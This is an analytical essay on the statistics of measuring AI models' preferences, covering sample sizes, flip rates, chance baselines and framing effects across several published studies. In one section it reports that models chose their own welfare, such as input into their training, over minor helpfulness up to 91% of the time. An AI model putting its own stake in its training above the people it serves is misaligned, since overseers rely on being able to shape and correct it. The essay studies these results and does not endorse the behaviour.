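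If an evaluator repeats this comparison on the twenty invented tasks, the correlation between reported and acted rankings will have only twenty data points, one for each task. A correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% interval from about −0.16 to 0.66, which includes both no relation and a fairly strong one. More trials per task make the twenty points more accurate, but only more tasks can narrow the interval much.

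### When words and actions disagree

A model might reliably pick debugging over copying when asked, but be equally likely to do either when given a free choice. One interpretation is that it never preferred debugging. On a common view, preferring something partly means being disposed to bring it about, so a ranking that appears only in one-letter answers reflects how the model answers questions. Zhou and Ackerman lean this way. They argue that the usual methods don't find desires that motivate behaviour, and that an alarming ranking is therefore not necessarily a safety concern.

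The other reading is that stated and acted preferences are separate patterns, and each can be stable. Economists have long known that people's choices often differ from what they say they prefer, and few would conclude that those people have no preferences. On this reading, the model has one ranking when it answers questions and possibly another when it acts, and the evaluator would be wrong to use the first to predict the second.

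Abels and colleagues provide some evidence that language models' responses to preference tests and their actions follow separate patterns. They estimated the models' concern for their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, first from 15 standard preference tests and then from choices in three games about shared resources. The estimates from the tests didn't consistently predict play in the games, but a model of behaviour fitted to one game helped to predict play in the others.

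A player who takes too much from a shared pool may be selfish, or may be making the mistake of not looking ahead to the round when the pool runs out. Their model therefore estimates what a player values, how far ahead it plans, how much it discounts later rounds and how often it repeats its last move. Some of what carries over between games could be these habits rather than preferences.

The evaluator can test which reading fits the debugging example by repeating the acted choices. If the tasks the model takes up in one set of sessions predict those it takes up in the next, it has a stable acted ranking, whether or not that matches the stated one. If the acted choices look random even though the test can detect other influences, nothing in that behaviour corresponds to the stated ranking. Eleos's results fit more naturally with a separate acted ranking, because the mismatch was partly systematic.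 The writing experiment fits better with a stated ranking that has no counterpart in behaviour, since the models' rankings had no detectable effect on their work.

An evaluator can report a stable stated ranking as a finding about how the model answers questions. To claim that the model will act on that ranking, the evaluator also needs trials of the action itself.

### After a model update

Each version of a model is a separate subject, so the evaluator can't pool a new version's answers with the old ones. Tagliabue and Dung's results suggest how much can change between versions. When entry was free, 26% of the letters Claude Sonnet 3.7 read were on its favourite themes, compared with 55% for Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison is rough, because the two models had different favourite themes and Sonnet 3.7's sessions were half as long.

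The old ranking is still useful as a prediction fixed in advance, and checking it takes far fewer trials than building a new ranking. If it predicted 90% of the old version's choices on random pairs, about 86 new trials on randomly drawn pairs and prompts can detect a drop to 80% with 80% power.

Passing this check supports only the broad order, so a claim about a particular pair, such as proofreading over summarising, needs as many new trials as it did the first time. Checks across contexts and in action also have to be repeated, since an update could change what the model does as a coding assistant without changing its answers to the bare question.

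A provider can change the model behind a name, so the evaluator should record the exact version with every trial. Tagliabue and Dung, for instance, logged "claude-sonnet-4-20250514" rather than "Claude Sonnet 4". If the provider offers no fixed version, the evaluator can detect a change by repeating a small set of pairs every week, but only if they chose the pairs and the alarm threshold in advance.

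## The sample sizes and pass marks evaluators have used

Evaluators have run anywhere from one trial on a minority of pairs to ten or more on every pair, and their criteria for a stable result differ just as much. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) asked GPT-5.1 to choose between every pair of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times each. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (Seulki Lee, 2026) collected 366,120 choices, but spread them over eight models and thousands of situations, with five trials in each. The table compares these two protocols with six others, and $M$ is the number of repeats per prompt.

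| Protocol | Options | Pairs compared | Trials per pair | Variants | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 outcomes | 8,965 of 124,750 | 20 | both orders | held-out accuracy | 92.0% for GPT-4o |
| Chawla and colleagues | 50 items per list | all 1,225 | 8 × $M$ | four wordings, both orders | test for a single ordering | every model failed |
| Anthropic, task ranking | 3,600 tasks | up to 90,000 of 6.5 million | about 1 | six framings, ranked separately | correlation between framings | 0.73 to 0.89, with one exception at 0.48 |
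| Anthropic, welfare trade-offs | welfare measures and six kinds of good outcome | – | 30 | wordings and orders | flip rate | 8% for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Autenrieth | 144 scenarios | all 10,296 | 10 | both orders | transitivity and accuracy | 99.78% and 92.79% |
| Jee and Shaw, repeats | 200 films | 40 | 10 | none | average majority share of at least 0.95 | 0.959 to 1.000 |
| Jee and Shaw, five runs | 200 films | 4,000 comparisons per run | about 1 in total | random order | average rank correlation above 0.80 | lowest 0.831 |
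| Seulki Lee, values | 10 values | 45, each in 63 situations | 5 per situation | a new story each time | all five choices agree | 57.4% to 69.2% |

These evaluators share no standard for the number of trials or the score that counts as stable. Jee and Shaw set their pass marks before the analysis, but took them from general guidance on the reliability of measurements. Autenrieth set criteria in advance for deciding whether his 23 human experts agreed, but gives none for the model. The procedure in *Utility Engineering* is the nearest thing to a convention. Autenrieth copied its prompt, temperature and Thurstonian model, but ran half as many trials per pair.

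### Many tasks, few comparisons each

Anthropic has tested its models' task preferences since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The test in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covered 3,600 tasks. Of these, 3,170 resembled everyday requests. The other 430 included harmful tasks and tasks that let the model explore a topic of its choice.

The test was a 50-round Swiss tournament scored with Elo. Anthropic doesn't say how many comparisons each task had, but a Swiss tournament gives each entrant one opponent per round, usually one with a similar score. Each task therefore had about 50 comparisons, which makes 90,000 in total, or at most 1.4% of all pairs.

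That is about 2.4 times the minimum for sorting 3,600 tasks without errors, almost the same ratio as in *Utility Engineering*. But *Utility Engineering* asked about each pair twenty times, while Anthropic apparently asked about most pairs once. If a task's comparisons are close to even, 50 of them give its score a standard error of about 0.28 on the log-odds scale. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3, as in the earlier estimate for 500 outcomes, a 95% interval for the rank of a task near the middle of the list would cover more than 500 places.

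The ranking is much better at showing what kinds of task a model prefers, because errors in individual scores largely average out over 3,600 tasks. Mythos Preview's scores correlated more strongly with task difficulty than those of any other model tested. It was the only model with a significant positive correlation between preference and agency, the freedom a task gives the model. But with 3,600 tasks, any correlation above about 0.03 is significant at the 5% level, so the preference for agency may still be weak.

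Difficult tasks also tended to be novel and complex, so the correlation with difficulty doesn't show that difficulty itself causes the preference. Anthropic therefore changed some of the tasks. Mythos Preview favored inventing new systems of music, mathematics or ecology as much as inventing languages, but it favored the language task much less when the task was reduced to a simple vocabulary list. These variations are better evidence about what drives the preference than more trials on the original tasks would have been.

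To test stability, Anthropic repeated the ranking with different prompts. In the standard prompt, it asked the model to complete whichever task it chose. It left out that request in a casual version, and in another it told the model that other agents would complete the leftover tasks. In three more, it asked the model to choose the most enjoyable, the most engaging or the most helpful task. Except for the helpfulness prompt, scores from different prompts correlated at between 0.73 and 0.89, which means that 15% to 24% of pairs changed order if the scores follow a joint normal distribution. The ranking by helpfulness, which measures something different, correlated with the standard one at only 0.48, or about 34% of pairs changing order under the same assumption.

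Some of these changes are probably noise. Anthropic doesn't report the correlation between two runs of the standard prompt, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.73 and 1 comes from the new wording. Harmful tasks probably stay near the bottom under most prompts, which raises the correlation without showing that the order of ordinary tasks is stable. This may partly explain why the casual version agreed fairly well with the standard one, whereas Eleos found only a weak match between reported and chosen preferences among harmless tasks.

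Later system cards may use different sample sizes. The Claude Opus 4.8 card of May 2026 has a section on task preferences, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Opus 4.8 Part 2*. Anthropic released a newer model in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the welfare assessment in that model's card "contained few surprises".

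### A low flip rate and a large framing effect

The Mythos Preview card also describes a test of how the model weighs its own welfare against being helpful or harmless. Anthropic interviewed the model about its situation and collected the changes it suggested, such as having input into its training. Anthropic then asked whether the model would prefer one of these changes or an outcome such as saving a user several hours of work.

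Anthropic asked each question 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options. It measured consistency by the flip rate, the share of answers that disagree with the model's majority answer. Mythos Preview had a flip rate of 8%, and every other model tested had a rate below 24%.

Thirty varied trials are a reasonable number for one choice. If each counts as independent, the model has to give the same answer at least 21 times to show a preference at the 5% level. A model that truly favors one option 80% of the time will reach that mark about 94% of the time, and one that favors it 70% of the time will reach it about 59% of the time.

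But the 30 trials all used the same general framing, and changing it had a large effect. The default prompt began by mentioning Anthropic's model welfare team. A neutral version left this out, and a third version added a note that models may undervalue their own welfare because of their training. The table shows how often each model chose its own welfare over minor helpfulness.

| Model | Neutral | Welfare team | Note about training |
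|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |

The first row corrects a probable error in the card. Anthropic most likely swapped two of Mythos Preview's rates, 83% and 91%, in a later passage. It first gives 83% as the rate with the welfare-team prompt, but later gives 91% for the same prompt and writes that the note about training makes the rate "rise" to 83%, which is lower. For the other two models, the welfare-team figure is the middle one of the three and matches the figure given earlier.

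On either reading, Mythos Preview's rate varies by 32 percentage points. Opus 4.6 chose its own welfare slightly less than half the time with the neutral prompt and 80% of the time when the prompt mentioned the welfare team, so the framing changed which option it chose more often. Testing a hundred rewordings of the welfare-team prompt would not have revealed this effect, because they would all have mentioned the welfare team.

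The comparison between models is more stable, since they ranked in the same order under all three framings. Harmlessness also limited the preference for welfare. With the default prompt, Mythos Preview chose its own welfare only 12% of the time when the alternative was avoiding a minor harm, such as a user receiving an insult.

The average rates also hide large differences between the suggested changes. On average, five models chose the chance to form lasting relationships over minor helpfulness 88% of the time, but chose the ability to end an interaction over it only 23% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't conclude from the 83% that Mythos Preview would choose any particular change over minor helpfulness.

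### What a coin-flipper would score

It might seem that a model answering at random would have a flip rate of 50%. The true figure is lower because the evaluator identifies the majority after seeing the answers. If 30 coin flips come up 17 heads and 13 tails, heads becomes the majority and only 13 of the 30 count as flips. For an even number of answers $n$, a coin-flipper's expected flip rate is

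$$\frac12-\frac{1}{2^{n+1}}\binom{n}{n/2}$$

| Answers per choice | Coin-flipper's flip rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 31% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 30 | 43% |
| 100 | 46% |

Flip rates from studies with different numbers of trials are therefore not directly comparable. An evaluator can avoid this problem by taking every pair of answers to the same question and reporting the share that disagree. For a model that chooses between two options by coin flip, this share averages 50% regardless of the number of trials.

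Mythos Preview's 8% is far below the 43% that random choice would give, so the model wasn't choosing at random on every question. But the average doesn't show how the flips are distributed across questions. The model might favour one option by about 92 to 8 on every question, or it might answer about 19% of the questions at random and give the same answer every time on the rest. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by reporting how many questions got the same answer every time and how many were close to an even split.

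Jee and Shaw measure the share of ten repeats that match the majority answer. They describe 0.5 as the level of chance, but a model answering at random would average 0.62. Their pass mark of 0.95 is well above that, but it applies to the average over all the pairs. A model could therefore be expected to reach it while answering about 13% of pairs at random, if it gave the same answer every time on each of the others.

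Some criteria are impossible to fail. Seulki Lee measures the share of cases where all five choices agreed, and also defines "majority consistency" as agreement between at least three of the five. With only two possible answers, at least three of any five choices always agree, so every model scores 100%, even one choosing by coin flip. Requiring at least four to agree would be a real test, which a model choosing by coin flip would pass 37.5% of the time, and requiring all five would lower that to 6.25%.

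The scores of 57.4% to 69.2% for full agreement are therefore far above chance. They also understate how consistent the models are, because one different answer makes the whole set of five count as a failure. A model that picks its favourite 92% of the time would give five matching answers in 66% of cases and thirty matching answers in only 8%.

When five answers don't all agree, one or two are in the minority, so the flip rate for that set is 20% or 40%. The eight models' overall flip rates must therefore be between about 6% and 17%. Mythos Preview's 8% is within that range, although "8% flips" sounds much more consistent than "full agreement in 60% of cases". The questions and the number of trials differ too much to say which models were more consistent.

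### Agreement at temperature zero

Jee and Shaw ran their ten repeats at temperature zero, where even a slight preference produces the same answer nearly every time. Their 0.95 pass mark is therefore mainly a useful check that the software is repeatable, and passing it isn't evidence of a strong preference.

Their second check, which compared five separate runs, is better at catching a position effect because each run shuffled the option order. A model that always answered "A" would produce unrelated rankings and fail. But the correlation measures how reliable the ranking procedure is, not how often the model would choose the same film at a higher temperature.

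Seulki Lee's models also answered at temperature zero, but the five variants differed more than rewordings usually do. For each variant, the model wrote a new dilemma about the same two values, such as security and self-direction in healthcare, and then chose between them. This avoids bias from stories written by the evaluator. However, a model might reasonably favour security in one story and self-direction in another, or write a story that makes one value look better. Its answers could therefore differ between variants because of the stories, even if its priorities are stable.

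Lee also repeated some of the questions after three to four weeks, and 91.7% to 98.6% of the choices stayed the same. Lee concludes that most of the instability comes from the variants and little from randomness. Comparing the repeat figures directly with the 57.4% to 69.2% exaggerates the difference, because five answers have more chances to disagree than two.

A fairer comparison is how often any two of the five variants disagreed. If one answer in five differs from the rest, 40% of the pairs disagree, and if two differ, 60% do. Two variants therefore disagreed somewhere between 12% and 26% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 8.3% for the original test and the retest. This supports Lee's conclusion, though the gap is much smaller than the one between the published scores.

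### How easy comparisons raise the score

Autenrieth tested every pair ten times, five in each order, so no pair depends on an indirect comparison. GPT-5.1 answered unanimously on about 74% of pairs. But after a Bonferroni correction for 10,296 pairs, an evaluator would need 19 unanimous answers on a pair to establish a preference, so ten trials can't establish one for any pair. The study can support claims about the overall order much better than claims about particular pairs, and both kinds of claim are limited to the one German wording it used.

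Autenrieth tested 10,000 random triads for cycles and found 22, which gives the transitivity score of 99.78%. He compares this with about 75% for random answers, which would be the right baseline with one trial per pair. With ten trials, random answers split five to five on about a quarter of pairs. If a tie can't be part of a cycle, random answers would score about 89%.

The choice of scenarios raises the score further, because most people would find some pairs easy to choose between. For each of 48 educational principles, Autenrieth wrote one scenario that followed the principle, one that was neutral and one that contradicted it. The lowest-ranked scenario portrayed Western culture as superior, and the highest-ranked one automatically adapted materials for learners with impaired vision.

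A model could judge scenarios only by kind, always preferring those that follow a principle to neutral ones, and neutral ones to those that contradict a principle, even when the principles differ. If it chose at random between two scenarios of the same kind, its choices would be about 99% transitive, and a ranking would predict about 84% of them. GPT-5.1 scored higher on both measures, so it probably also had preferences between scenarios of the same kind. But the evidence for those preferences is its improvement over 99% and 84%, which is much smaller than its improvement over chance.

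The 92.79% accuracy also calls for some caution. Autenrieth appears to have calculated it on the same pairs he used to fit the utility model, though with 288 parameters and more than 10,000 pairs, this probably raised it only slightly. GPT-5.1 also split its answers evenly on 1,018 pairs, leaving 9,278 with a majority for the utility model to predict. Autenrieth reports 9,554 correct predictions, so at least 276 of them must have been for pairs with no majority.

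A high rank correlation can also hide disorder among similar options. Suppose two rankings of the twenty invented tasks agree on which five are favourites, which ten are in the middle and which five are least preferred, but order the tasks within each group at random. Their rank correlation still averages 0.85. The average is almost the same for 200 films in groups of 50, 100 and 50. A model that can only separate the best quarter, the middle half and the worst quarter would therefore be expected to pass Jee and Shaw's mark of 0.80.

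For Claude Haiku 4.5, the lowest-scoring model at 0.831, a normal approximation implies that about 18% of film pairs changed order from one run to another. Jee and Shaw based their final ranking on the average scores from all five runs, which is more reliable than any single run. If they repeated the whole experiment, the two averaged rankings for Haiku should correlate at about 0.96, with roughly 9% of pairs changing order. This is stable enough for their main comparison between critically acclaimed and commercially successful films, since each group contains 80 films, but not for establishing the exact order of films with similar scores.
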